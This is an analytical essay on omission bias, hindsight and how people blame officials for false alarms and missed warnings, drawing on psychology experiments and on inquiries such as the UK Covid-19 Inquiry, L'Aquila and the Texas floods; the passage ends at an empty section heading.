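*Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments on how a person's role affects omission bias. Participants read about someone who harmed another person by an act, such as lying, or by an equivalent omission, such as deliberately withholding the truth. The stories differed in how close the two people were (friends or strangers, for example) and whether one was the other's superior. Participants judged acts worse than omissions, but the gap was smaller when the role carried more responsibility for the victim.

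In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) describes a story in which a person selling a car knows of a possible fault. Participants thought it worse for the seller to keep quiet about the fault if the buyer was a friend than if he was a stranger, but they judged a lie about it almost equally harshly whoever the buyer was. Friendship therefore narrowed the gap between lying and keeping quiet by increasing the blame for silence. If the same is true of a mayor, her duty to the town will make people less lenient with her for doing nothing than they would be with a private person, but no more forgiving of deaths on the evacuation route.

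It is unclear whether the gap disappears or only narrows. In their abstract, Haidt and Baron claim only that it was greater in low-responsibility roles. In the publication list on his website, Haidt writes that the difference "goes away" when the role required the person to look out for the victim. Neither summary gives an effect size, nor does Baron's account of the car sale, so the safer conclusion is that the gap narrowed. Even if it closed completely, people would blame failing to act only as much as acting.

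Later research only partly supports this result. Yeung, Yay and Feldman's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* is an early version of the meta-analysis that produced the 0.45 figure. In one of its statistical models, responsibility for the victim made no significant difference, but in another, omission bias was stronger when the person had no clear responsibility. The researchers called for a large replication of Haidt and Baron's work.

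Baron notes that the share of participants who show omission bias ranges from zero to over 90%, depending on the story. It was over 90% when refusing to shoot one prisoner led to the deaths of three others. In some unpublished data, nobody showed the bias when a person had planned a crime with someone else and then failed to prevent it. His part in the planning had already made him responsible for the harm.

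Officials also become responsible by accepting a role. In Baron's example, a patient can sue her own doctor, who agreed to look after her, for failing to alert her to a worrying blood test, but she can't sue another doctor who happened to see the results. Baron also accepts that doing nothing can be right when a decision belongs to someone else, because people who step into each other's roles weaken a useful division of authority. By this reasoning, a county engineer who has no power to evacuate the town has a better excuse than the mayor for not ordering an evacuation, as long as he told her what he knew. But Baron weighs the damage to lines of authority against other harms. If the mayor could not be reached and the levee was already failing, the engineer should probably have sounded the siren himself.

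A duty to prevent harm can also change what people think someone intended. In the three preregistered experiments in *Unjustifiably Irresponsible* (2021), 788 people judged how intentional a harm was. They tended to see it as intentional neglect when someone's role made him responsible for preventing it. People are lenient towards omissions partly because they think the person intended less harm, so an official who fails to act may lose some of that leniency.

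### When a subordinate makes the decision

*A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018) gives little reason to think that a mayor can avoid blame by leaving a decision to her duty officer. In the study, 209 people read online about a manager and a technician discussing a cheaper spare part that would increase their company's emissions. In some versions the manager decided to install it, and in others he left the decision to the technician.

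Participants blamed the manager more than the technician, no matter which of them had made the decision. They blamed the manager about as much when he left the decision to the technician as when he made it himself. Yet when the technician decided, participants thought the two men had caused the harm about equally. If the part reduced emissions instead, the technician got more of the praise.

*With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility* (2023) extends this research to China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In all five countries, differences in rank and in duties of care affected how people assigned blame and causation when two people made a decision together.

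These results concern rank more than omissions. The manager and the technician did something harmful, whereas a mayor who holds off fails to prevent a harm. Rank may also increase blame for acts. According to Willemsen and colleagues, Haidt and Baron's participants judged a harmful action much more blameworthy when a superior did it than when an employee did. So a mayor may face more blame than a private person whichever choice she makes, and we cannot tell from her rank alone which choice people will blame more.

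### After an earlier failure

The best evidence that people can judge inaction more harshly than action comes from research on regret. But a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the opposite pattern. One investor switches his shares to another company, and another considers switching but decides not to. Both would have been $1,200 better off if they had chosen differently. Most people think the investor who switched feels more regret.

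An earlier failure can reverse this result. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) found this in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, using stories about two football coaches. Some students read that both coaches had lost their previous match 4–0. One coach then fielded three new players, the other kept his team unchanged, and both lost again, 3–0. Other students read that the coaches had won the previous match, or read nothing about it. The table combines the answers from three experiments, with about 130 students in each row.

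| Previous match | Coach who changed his team feels more regret | Coach who changed nothing feels more regret |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

Zeelenberg and colleagues call the finding in the last row the inaction effect. They think a bad result gives people a reason to act, so leaving the team alone becomes stranger than changing it.

A reviewer is more interested in blame than in the coach's regret. Seventy-five of the students also rated how responsible each coach was for the defeat, on a seven-point scale. After an earlier loss, they gave the coach who changed nothing 5.2 and the coach who changed his team 3.2. After an earlier win, the ratings were 2.9 and 4.6 respectively. When the earlier match was not mentioned, both coaches got 4.0. The responsibility ratings statistically accounted for the effect of the earlier match on regret.

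Picking the team was both coaches' job in every version of the story. Yet when the students knew nothing about the previous match, most of them named the coach who had acted as the one who would feel more regret. Having a duty was therefore not enough to make people regret inaction more. For regret, at least, the usual pattern reversed only after an earlier failure.

The earlier failure also had to be informative. In another experiment, 100 students read that both coaches' amateur teams had lost heavily, either to other amateurs or to professionals, before losing to an amateur team. When the first loss was to amateurs, 42 of 50 students thought the passive coach would feel more responsible for the second loss, compared with 28 of 50, close to an even split, when it was to professionals. An amateur coach learns very little about what is wrong with his team from losing to professionals.

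A mayor whose levee leaked last spring should therefore expect harsh judgment if she does not act this spring and the town floods. A flood in a distant town with a different kind of levee should affect that judgment less. Real voters may not make this distinction, though, because the students read a simple story that made the difference between amateurs and professionals obvious.

Another important weakness in the comparison with evacuations is that nobody dies when a coach fields three new players, so the students did not have to weigh a harm caused by the active coach. No experiment described here combines a recent disaster with an order that itself kills people.

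The inaction effect can mislead a reviewer as well as inform him. Suppose Official B's town flooded last year, and this year he takes no action when forecasters put the flood risk at 1%. If the earlier flood exposed a weak levee, the forecasters should already have included that weakness in the 1%. A reviewer who accepts the forecast but says that B had to act because of last year's flood is counting that flood twice.

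An earlier false alarm might have the opposite effect. After a needless evacuation, not evacuating may seem the natural correction, and people may be harsher on a mayor who evacuates again. This follows from Zeelenberg and colleagues' explanation, but they did not test it.

### Whether people favour action in general

Some researchers think people are inclined to act even when nothing has gone wrong. In 2007, Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues published a study of 286 penalty kicks in professional football. The goalkeepers stayed in the centre of the goal for only 18 of them and saved 6 (33%), compared with about 13% when they dived to one side. The researchers suggested that diving is the norm, so a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal he concedes while standing still.

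This evidence is weaker than it looks. At the usual rate, the goalkeepers would have saved two or three of those 18 kicks, so the whole difference comes from three or four saves. They may have stayed put when they had already guessed where the ball was going. If goalkeepers stood still more often, kickers would soon stop aiming at the centre, so the 33% does not show how many kicks they would then save. The study also did not measure how much anyone blamed the goalkeepers. An evacuation, unlike a dive, can be expensive and dangerous.

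In 2000, Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser discussed a similar taste for action in environmental policy. They recognised that people often have good reasons to act, and considered the taste a bias only when it leads people to act without those reasons. A mayor who likes to be seen doing something is not biased if she evacuates at a 5% risk, because she should evacuate at that risk anyway.

Whether people prefer action seems to depend on what they expect to happen. *Are actions better than inactions* (Sunderrajan, 2021) describes omission bias alongside a proposed tendency to choose action when people expect good results. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) suggests that social norms generally favour action, but that the possibility of harm can reverse this preference. An evacuation may save lives but also risks deaths on the road,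 so neither tendency clearly applies.

### Warnings, written triggers and what others would have done

People probably blame an official more for failing to act when a specific warning is on record. *The omission strategy* mentions the possibility that people excuse omissions partly because they are unsure what the person intended. If so, a timestamped message telling the mayor that the east levee is seeping removes some of that excuse. This is an inference, since none of these experiments varied whether an official had received a warning.

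There is some indirect evidence that officials are blamed more for failing to act when they have been warned. Baron describes a study in which American and Indian students judged whether someone had to donate bone marrow to a patient who needed it. Indian students thought the obligation was greater if the patient had specifically asked, while American students were less affected by this. A warning resembles a request because it is addressed to someone who can help. Unlike a request, it may also add information about the danger, and if this raises the probability above the threshold for acting, the extra blame is fair.

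A written rule, such as one to evacuate when the river reaches six metres, may have a similar effect, because an official who fails to act is then breaking the rule. This is also an inference, since none of the experiments described here tested it.

The effect of expecting that others would have acted has better experimental support, at least for regret. Feldman and colleagues distinguish three things that can make a choice seem normal: what the person has done before, what the situation or role calls for, and what other people do. They report that each separately affects how much regret people expect, and that the effects add up. So a mayor who usually evacuates, faces an obvious emergency and knows that every neighbouring mayor has evacuated may be blamed especially harshly if she doesn't evacuate and the town floods. This assumes that blame follows the same pattern as regret, which is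 plausible but needs testing.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that in societies that strongly favour action, high expectations could make an action look like an omission. For example, a mayor might open a shelter and advise residents near the river to leave. If people expected her to evacuate the whole town, they may remember her as having done nothing.

The neighbouring mayors' orders are useful evidence for a reviewer judging her decision if those mayors had the same information and judged it independently. The orders don't prove she was wrong, because the other mayors may have had worse levees or higher forecasts, or they may all have followed whoever acted first.

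### How the default decides what counts as acting

In all these cases, the judgment depends on what people think would have happened if the official had done nothing. Feldman and colleagues describe defaults as reference points, so departing from the default seems like an act and accepting it seems like an omission. In most towns, people stay at home by default. But if the protocol starts an evacuation automatically at six metres, the default is that people leave, and a mayor who wants them to stay has to cancel the evacuation.

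This can reverse a biased reviewer's verdict without changing anyone's risk. In the earlier town, evacuating causes four deaths and a flood would drown 200 people. Suppose a reviewer counts each death caused by an act as one and a half deaths, and let p be the probability of a flood.

| Default | Deaths he counts if the town evacuates | Deaths he counts if it does not | Flood risk above which he favours evacuating |
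|---|---|---|---|
| People stay unless the mayor orders them out | 6 | 200p | 3% |
| People leave unless the mayor cancels | 4 | 300p | 1.3% |

The unbiased threshold is 2%. At a risk of 2.5%, this reviewer would condemn a mayor who orders an evacuation where staying is the default, and also one who cancels an evacuation where leaving is the default. At any risk between 1.3% and 3%, he faults a mayor who departs from the default.

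Some of the difference in blame between the two towns may be legitimate. If hydrologists chose six metres after years of study, the trigger is evidence about the risk. Hospitals relying on the protocol may have begun moving patients, so cancelling would cause confusion. The mayor may also have a duty to follow the rule even if she disagrees with it. A reviewer can count all of these against her without showing omission bias.

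### Reversing the default as a check

A reviewer can test his own verdict by rewriting the case file with the default reversed and everything else the same. The new default should be arbitrary, such as a factory setting on the siren timer, because an official protocol would add a duty that was not in the original case.

In Official B's rewritten file, the sirens will start an evacuation at nine o'clock unless he switches them off. He reads the forecast, which gives a 1% chance of a flood, and switches them off, and the town floods. A reviewer who excused B for giving no order but would condemn him for switching off the sirens should try to name a relevant difference between the two files. If he can't, he was either too lenient before or is too harsh now, and he can find out which by comparing the forecast with the action threshold. The threshold here was 2.5%, so B was right in both versions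 and the reviewer would be too harsh in condemning him.

In Official A's rewritten file, the forecast is 5%, and she lets the sirens start the evacuation. The town doesn't flood. If the reviewer sees this as sensible caution but saw her original order as panic, the reviewer was penalising her for giving the order.

No study described here has tested whether this check improves reviewers' verdicts. The nearest research concerns moral dilemmas. Byrd's *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* presents eight studies by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, who tried to separate a general preference for inaction from people's concern for consequences and for moral norms. This required some dilemmas in which the norm favours acting and others in which it favours doing nothing. Critics object that participants may not share the researchers' assumptions about which outcome is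 worse or which choice the norm supports, and that this problem is hard to avoid when the act and the omission are swapped.

A reviewer could have the same difficulty. He may assume that B had some special reason to touch the switch, or that whoever set the timer knew something about the river. Writing out what B knew at nine o'clock in both versions would make these assumptions easier to spot.

Comparing the two files may also fail to change the reviewer's mind. Some students who compared John West's recommendation with his silence still judged the recommendation more harshly, even though they agreed that his intention was the same. A reviewer who still judges the two files differently at least knows that his verdict on B depends on how somebody set the timer, and he can say so in his report.

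## How inquiries and courts have judged alarms and missed warnings

Participants in the experiments read short cases, and some learned the exact odds. Reviewers of real decisions get thousands of documents and no agreed probability, and they usually have a disaster to explain. A good test of their verdict is whether they would have reached it if they had seen only the documents that existed when the official decided.

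### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

In January 2020, Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, was worried about a new coronavirus spreading in China. Lott-Lavigna (2023), in *Jonathan Van-Tam was 'seriously concerned' by Covid threat in January 2020*, reports that his superior, Chris Whitty, later defended the decision not to act on those fears. In February, Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings, and work slowed over the half-term school holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). On 16 March, the government advised people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance from others, and it imposed a lockdown from 23 March. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* puts the UK's death toll at 227,000 by 2023.

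Baroness Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Her second report, published in November 2025, covered decisions by the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) lists the main findings. Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late", although she accepted that ministers often had no right answer available.

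Three months after the lockdown began, researchers at King's College London (2020) asked for an inquiry free of hindsight bias. Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* Hallett's view that a fair assessment has to put decisions in context, and that ministers at first lacked data and a full understanding of how the disease spread. In her report, Hallett accepts that simply monitoring the situation was reasonable in the earliest weeks, but she does not accept uncertainty as an excuse from mid-February.

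Her verdict combines several findings, and some of them depend on the outcome more than others.

Hallett's finding that February was a "lost month" depends least on hindsight. All four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case, the planners' term for how bad things could plausibly get, the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. That scenario gives the loss used to set the threshold for action, but not the probability of that loss. But the steps that ministers neglected in February, such as meeting more often and planning for restrictions, were cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of serious preparation costs £1 billion and would avert £100 billion of losses in a pandemic. Preparing is then worthwhile if the risk of a pandemic is above 1%, and by mid-February few experts would have put the risk that low.

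*GRF insights from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on pandemic lessons*, from ISRM, a professional body for risk managers, goes further in defending the inquiry. It argues that because the warnings were visible at the time, the report is not an exercise in hindsight at all. Visible warnings are not quite enough to rule out hindsight, since the warnings before Pearl Harbor were visible too. Before treating Van-Tam's concern as decisive, a reviewer would want to know how often senior medical officers had been equally worried about outbreaks that faded away.

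### Whether the lockdown should have come a week earlier

Hallett also found that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. This is harder to establish from what officials knew at the time, because a lockdown closes schools and businesses, so the threshold for ordering one is much higher than for holding a planning meeting.

Ministers had reasons to wait. Barker, in *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, mentions a belief that the public might tire of restrictions that came too early and lasted too long. Infection and hospital data were poor, and scientific advisers had not appreciated how soon patients might overwhelm the health service. Hallett found that the governments had clear and compelling advice to lock down on 23 March. If the advice a week earlier was less clear, ministers who waited have a better defence, and some of the criticism should move to their advisers.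 Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, makes a similar argument, complaining that the inquiry hides how wrong the experts were in early 2020 (BBC, 2025). He is not a neutral witness, because Hallett had criticised him, but his point still matters.

Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, explains the basis for the finding in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, where he quotes Hallett as accepting "the consensus of the evidence before it" that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Some of that evidence was testimony at hearings in 2023 and 2024 from witnesses who knew how the first wave had ended, so their agreement may reflect hindsight as well as the facts of March 2020. Minutes, emails and advice written before 16 March would be better evidence of what ministers should have done, and the consensus is stronger the more it depends on them.

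### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

According to the report's executive summary, modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure, which made headlines, came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London.

The estimate that the delay caused 23,000 deaths cannot show that ministers made the wrong decision, because the modelling dates from 2021, after the decision was made. Whether or not reviewers accept the estimate, they could judge waiting on 16 March to have been reasonable or reckless.

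The figure also comes from modelling a different decision from the one in the summary. Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, reports in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that he checked the model's assumptions with Ferguson. The model started both sets of measures a week earlier than they actually began, with the voluntary ones on about 9 March and the lockdown on about 16 March. To match that scenario, the prime minister would have had to do more than order a lockdown on 16 March. He would have had to start acting on 9 March, when he knew less.

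Humpherson also objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the estimate was, but he did not question the inquiry's conclusions about timing. Connah conceded that "established" was too definitive, and noted that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He conceded less on the voluntary measures, replying that the academic paper behind the estimate had not made its assumption clear and that the finding rested on the evidence as a whole.

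Critics wanted more than a change of wording. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) describes an analysis in which Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the estimate depends on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have responded to earlier restrictions. They also say that it mixes the effect of the law with the effect of voluntary changes in behaviour, a point Humpherson's letter supports. Johnston also reports a complaint that the modelling was never a peer-reviewed study, but this fits poorly with Humpherson's letter, which traces the 48% to an academic paper by Knock and others.

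In a broader criticism for UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton calls the inquiry's conclusion predetermined, citing its terms of reference and choice of witnesses. The terms of reference are weak evidence for this. Johnson set them, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, and he had little reason to design an inquiry that would condemn him. The choice of witnesses is a more reasonable objection, because if few of the 166 people who gave oral evidence doubted lockdowns, a consensus among them would be weaker evidence.

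Paton also cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and says it is not credible that one extra week could have cut them by almost half. But an average over many countries and dates does not show how many deaths a week's delay causes when infections are doubling every few days. It is disputed whether infections were still growing that fast. Paton relies on work by the statistician Simon Wood, who argues that infections in England were already falling before each national lockdown.

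If Wood is right, the case for an earlier lockdown is weaker, but the case for earlier action may be just as strong. Infections would have fallen because people had already changed their behaviour, and they might have changed it sooner if the government had asked them to. Hallett found that earlier advisory measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Paton finds it absurd and contradictory that Hallett wanted an earlier lockdown but says, in *Module 2 Report*, that she does not advocate national lockdowns. But one can consistently think that ministers should have acted early enough to avoid a lockdown and, having failed to, should have imposed one quickly.

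Paton's strongest objection is that Hallett never weighs the harm lockdowns did against the lives they saved. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that official statistics during the pandemic overstated the risk from Covid and understated the risks of the response. Hallett did criticise the governments for giving too little thought to the effects on schoolchildren, jobs and vulnerable people, but her summary estimates the deaths from waiting without a comparable estimate of the harm from acting. Readers will therefore find it easier to blame ministers for waiting than for acting. An earlier lockdown might have been shorter and so less harmful overall, but a reviewer would have to estimate that too.

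The verdict on autumn 2020 is easier to defend than the one on March. Hallett called it "inexcusable" that governments repeated many of their earlier failings, since experts had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic. The inaction effect may have made this judgment harsher, but the harshness is largely fair, because ministers had learned from the first wave how quickly infections grow and what delay can lead to.

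### Whom the inquiry blamed

Hallett criticised individuals as well as governments. Markson (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Hallett faulted Matt Hancock, then health secretary, for unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope, and Chris Wormald, its top civil servant, for failing to correct them. A reviewer can check these assurances against the department's records from the same week, so this criticism depends much less on the death toll than the criticism of the lockdown date does.

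A British public inquiry cannot decide anyone's civil or criminal liability. By the time the report appeared, Wormald had become cabinet secretary, the most senior post in the civil service. Some of the public wanted much heavier penalties. Wootton-Cane and Uddin report in *Covid inquiry latest* that a group of bereaved families accused Johnson of one of the gravest betrayals of the public in modern history and wanted him to lose his public funding. Scientists, who only advised, also faced personal attacks, which Hallett (2025) condemns in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*.

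### The landslide at Mount Maunganui

On 22 January 2026, a slope above a campground at Mount Maunganui in New Zealand collapsed and killed six people. Paul Davison, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the disaster in a report published that August. His account, which the Otago Daily Times quotes at length, relies far more on documents written before the outcome than the Covid verdict does.

In 1999, a consultant warned that it was imprudent to put holiday accommodation directly below the slopes. In 2006, another warning included an estimate that a debris flow like an earlier one would have about 30 people in its path and kill 21. Consultants repeated the warning over the following years, with the same marked aerial photograph. In late 2023 and again in mid-2025, the city council received a recommendation to adopt a trigger action response plan, which sets out in advance the signs that require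 an evacuation, but it did not adopt one.

On the morning of the landslide, after the area's heaviest rain in about 20 years, slips were already coming down around the mountain and muddy water was pouring from the foot of the slope. Some people who saw this suggested moving the campers. Nobody had been assigned to make that decision, so the campground manager had to make it without training or a plan.

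Davison wrote that no one could have known the slope would fail on that particular morning, but that the hazard was known and the council could have managed it cheaply. His central finding is about the general hazard, and the experiment with German judges found no clear hindsight bias in judgments about general hazards. He can also support the finding with papers that are up to 27 years old.

Hindsight may have affected a smaller part of his reasoning. He concluded that the plan's rainfall trigger would probably have been reached overnight, and that the muddy water should have set off a second trigger. But nobody had written the plan or chosen its triggers, and someone imagining them after the landslide can easily place them where they would have worked. The council's engineers might have set the rainfall figure higher to avoid emptying a full campground in midsummer. Still, a trigger reached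 only in the heaviest rain in 20 years causes few false alarms, so a cautious council could have accepted it.

Davison blamed the organisation because neither the teams in charge of the mountain nor those in charge of the campground had clear responsibility for the slope, and restructuring had scattered the staff who remembered the old reports. He expressly declined to criticise the manager. He also found that no individual had intentionally done wrong or caused the deaths, and made no findings about civil, criminal or disciplinary liability.

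That seems fair to the manager, who never accepted the role of judging landslides, but others may deserve blame. In both 2023 and 2025, someone either decided not to pursue the recommended plan or let it lapse without deciding. If reviewers blame only the system whenever responsibility is badly divided, officials have little reason to claim responsibility for a hazard. To address this, Davison recommends that every risk to life have a single accountable owner, so that future reviewers can identify who was responsible.

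### The Texas flood warnings

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded in central Texas and killed at least 135 people, including 37 children. Forecasters did issue warnings, and the dispute is about whom the warnings reached and when. The inspector general of the US Department of Commerce, who oversees the National Weather Service, audited the warnings after Democrats in Congress asked for an inquiry.

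Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* gives the main findings. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the area around Hunt at 1:14 a.m., about 106 minutes before the river there reached flood stage. Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, got only 26 minutes, compared with the service's goal of 65. Between 3:38 and 4:42 a.m., forecasters repeatedly called the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office without success. At 4:03 a.m., they raised the alert to a flash flood emergency, the most serious kind.

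The auditors objected to the way the service averages its warning times over a region. The simple average of 106 and 26 minutes is 66, just above the goal, so by that measure the service succeeded on a night when one town had only 26 minutes' warning.

The service set the 65-minute goal before the disaster, so the auditors did not invent a standard to fit it. However, lead time measures a result rather than a decision. It depends on how fast the river rose as well as on when the forecasters acted, so a sensible forecaster may miss the goal in a very sudden storm. To judge the forecasters, a reviewer would need to know what their radar and gauges showed about Kerrville at, say, 2 a.m. Lead time is also measured only for floods that happen, so a forecaster could improve it by warning earlier and more often, and the false alarms would not appear in the figure.

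Politicians had begun assigning blame before the audit. Democrats pointed to cuts in federal staff under President Trump, and the White House called this a lie. The auditors confirmed that the local office had six vacancies. Three of the posts had been left empty after the administration encouraged staff to retire early, including that of the warning coordinator, who keeps in touch with county officials. The staff told the auditors that the vacancies had not affected their forecasts, alerts or support to the county, though they may have been protecting their office or themselves. Calls had gone unanswered, and a coordinator might have had better contacts in the county or might only have called the same phones at 4 a.m. The stronger criticism is that nobody had assessed the risk of leaving the posts empty, because that was already true before the rain and does not depend on hindsight.

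### Criminal charges in L'Aquila and Valencia

Unlike those reviews, criminal courts can send people to prison. In early 2009, a series of small earthquakes alarmed people in L'Aquila, Italy, and a local technician claimed he could predict a large one. On 31 March, officials and scientists from a national risk commission met in the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April, a large earthquake killed 309 people.

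In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six others of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that the seven had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured the public. Relatives testified that victims who used to go outside after a tremor had stayed indoors that night because of what they had heard. Many scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the charge did not depend on prediction. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the other six and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that result a year later.

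The final verdict is more defensible than the first. Small earthquakes are rarely followed by a large one, so not evacuating the city may well have been right. But seismologists already knew that a series of small tremors does not make a large one less likely, so De Bernardinis's reassurance was wrong when he gave it. On this view, he was at fault for that reassurance, and the others were not at fault merely for failing to raise an alarm. The trial still depended on the outcome, because nobody would have brought a prosecution over the television interview if no large earthquake had followed.

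In the Spanish region of Valencia, the possible fault was a delay in warning residents about a flood. On the morning of 29 October 2024, the national weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain. The regional government did not send an alert to residents' phones until 8:11 p.m., when the water had already killed many people. More than 220 people died in the province. In March 2025, an investigating judge named Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her former deputy, as suspects in a negligent homicide case. The judge described the alert as late and the deaths as avoidable.

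The regional government said in its defence that the river authority had not told it how fast one of the ravines was rising. Phone logs and gauge readings from that afternoon can help to settle the dispute over what officials could have known. The weather agency's morning warning counts against the officials, though a warning of heavy rain is less specific than a report that a particular ravine is about to overflow.

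Carlos Mazón, the regional president, had spent much of that afternoon at a restaurant. He announced his resignation in November 2025, while the judge was still investigating and before any court had ruled on anyone's guilt. To convict an official, a court has to find negligence and show that an earlier alert would have saved particular people, but voters and party colleagues can force a leader out for being at lunch without proof of either.

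### Two alarms about influenza

Officials have also suffered consequences for raising an alarm. In early 1976, influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Laboratory tests identified a swine virus that scientists thought resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan in March and asked Congress for $135 million.

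The virus had not caused an outbreak anywhere else when vaccinations began in October, and it never caused a pandemic. In December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, the government stopped the programme because some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that can be fatal. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 in all.

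A new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer from his post in early 1977. Califano also asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to study what had gone wrong. They found that officials had been overconfident in theories based on little evidence, and had treated producing the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, without deciding in advance what would make them reconsider. Neither criticism depended on the pandemic's failure to arrive.

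Making the vaccine was easy to justify. Suppose a pandemic had only a 1% chance of occurring but would have killed 100,000 Americans, all of whom the vaccine would have saved. Spending $135 million would then have saved 1,000 lives on average, at $135,000 each. But by late summer, months had passed without another outbreak, and a pandemic was less likely than it had seemed in March. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited. A reviewer could have criticized it for not doing so in September 1976, before the first injection.

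In June 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another swine influenza. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine and antiviral drugs, but the illness was milder than many had feared. In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing an unjustified scare, and journalists revealed that some of its advisers had links to drug companies. Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme, chaired WHO's own review. In 2011, his committee reported no evidence of malfeasance, but criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for describing the pandemic's severity poorly.

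Whether this was a false alarm is debatable. The organization's criteria for a pandemic concerned how widely a virus had spread, and this one had spread around the world, although the severe pandemic that people feared did not occur. The critics were also judging by an outcome that nobody had yet measured properly. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus had killed at least 150,000 people in its first year. The suspicion about conflicts of interest was a better criticism, because a reviewer can investigate an adviser's contracts regardless of how the pandemic turned out.

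The criticism may have influenced British advisers in 2020. A book extract that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence describes the backlash over the country's expensive stockpile of the antiviral Tamiflu. Its author suggests that this "possibly made Chris [Whitty] wary" of a repeat, but this is weak evidence because the author is guessing at Whitty's motives. Mathers and Thomas (2024), in *Key findings from the 2023 Covid inquiry*, report that a lawyer for the inquiry asked whether the 2009 pandemic had led to concerns about overreacting.

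Penalties for officials have not been proportional to the harm. Sencer lost his post over a programme that harmed hundreds of people, and De Bernardinis received a criminal sentence for brief remarks on television. Margaret Chan, who led the World Health Organization in 2009, won a second term in 2012. Wormald became head of the civil service after a pandemic that killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

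### Which cases reach a reviewer

These cases cannot show whether officials suffer more for false alarms or for missed warnings, because they are not a random sample of emergency decisions. Six of the seven followed deaths from the hazard itself, and the other, in 1976, followed injuries from the response. When an official rightly ignores a weak warning, no harm follows and nobody investigates. When an official rightly evacuates a town before a flood, attention usually fades within days. If precautions prevent the harm altogether, as levee repairs might, people may even mistake the success for a false alarm.

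Cases that reach an inquiry can give a misleading picture of which errors put officials' jobs at risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over some years officials raise 1,000 false alarms and miss 20 warnings. Inquiries examine 10 of the false alarms, mostly the scandalous ones, and 18 of the missed warnings. Five officials in each group lose their jobs, all after an inquiry. False alarms look riskier for officials in the reviewed cases, with five job losses in 10 cases against five in 18, but missed warnings are far riskier across all cases, with five in 20 against five in 1,000.

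| | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cases an inquiry examines | 10 | 18 |
| Officials who lose their jobs | 5 | 5 |
| Share of examined cases | 50% | 28% |
| Share of all cases | 0.5% | 25% |

An official who misses a warning is 50 times as likely to lose her job as one who raises a false alarm. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that false alarms are more dangerous to an official's career. With other numbers, such a reader could instead wrongly conclude that missed warnings are more dangerous.

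Comparing places can help a little. Hallett compared four governments facing the same virus, and noted that Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown in the autumn of 2020 by responding quickly to outbreaks with strict local measures. The researchers at King's College London wanted comparisons with other countries, especially those better prepared than the UK. A fair comparison would also include countries that prepared well but did badly, or prepared badly but were lucky.

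Weather services can avoid the problem more easily than most agencies, because each warning leaves a dated record whether or not a flood follows. An inspector general could pick a hundred nights at random from those records, including nights when forecasters considered a warning and decided against it, and check each decision against the data they had at the time. The audit would also have to track what happened to the forecasters afterwards, because records that stop at the weather outcome don't show whether anyone was penalized for the decision.

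## How expected blame changes the next decision

An official who receives a warning has often read about what happened to the last official who received one. She knows that others will review her decision too, and this may affect what she decides. Blame for one emergency can therefore make the next decision better or worse, depending on how people divide blame between false alarms and missed warnings.

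### The blame threshold

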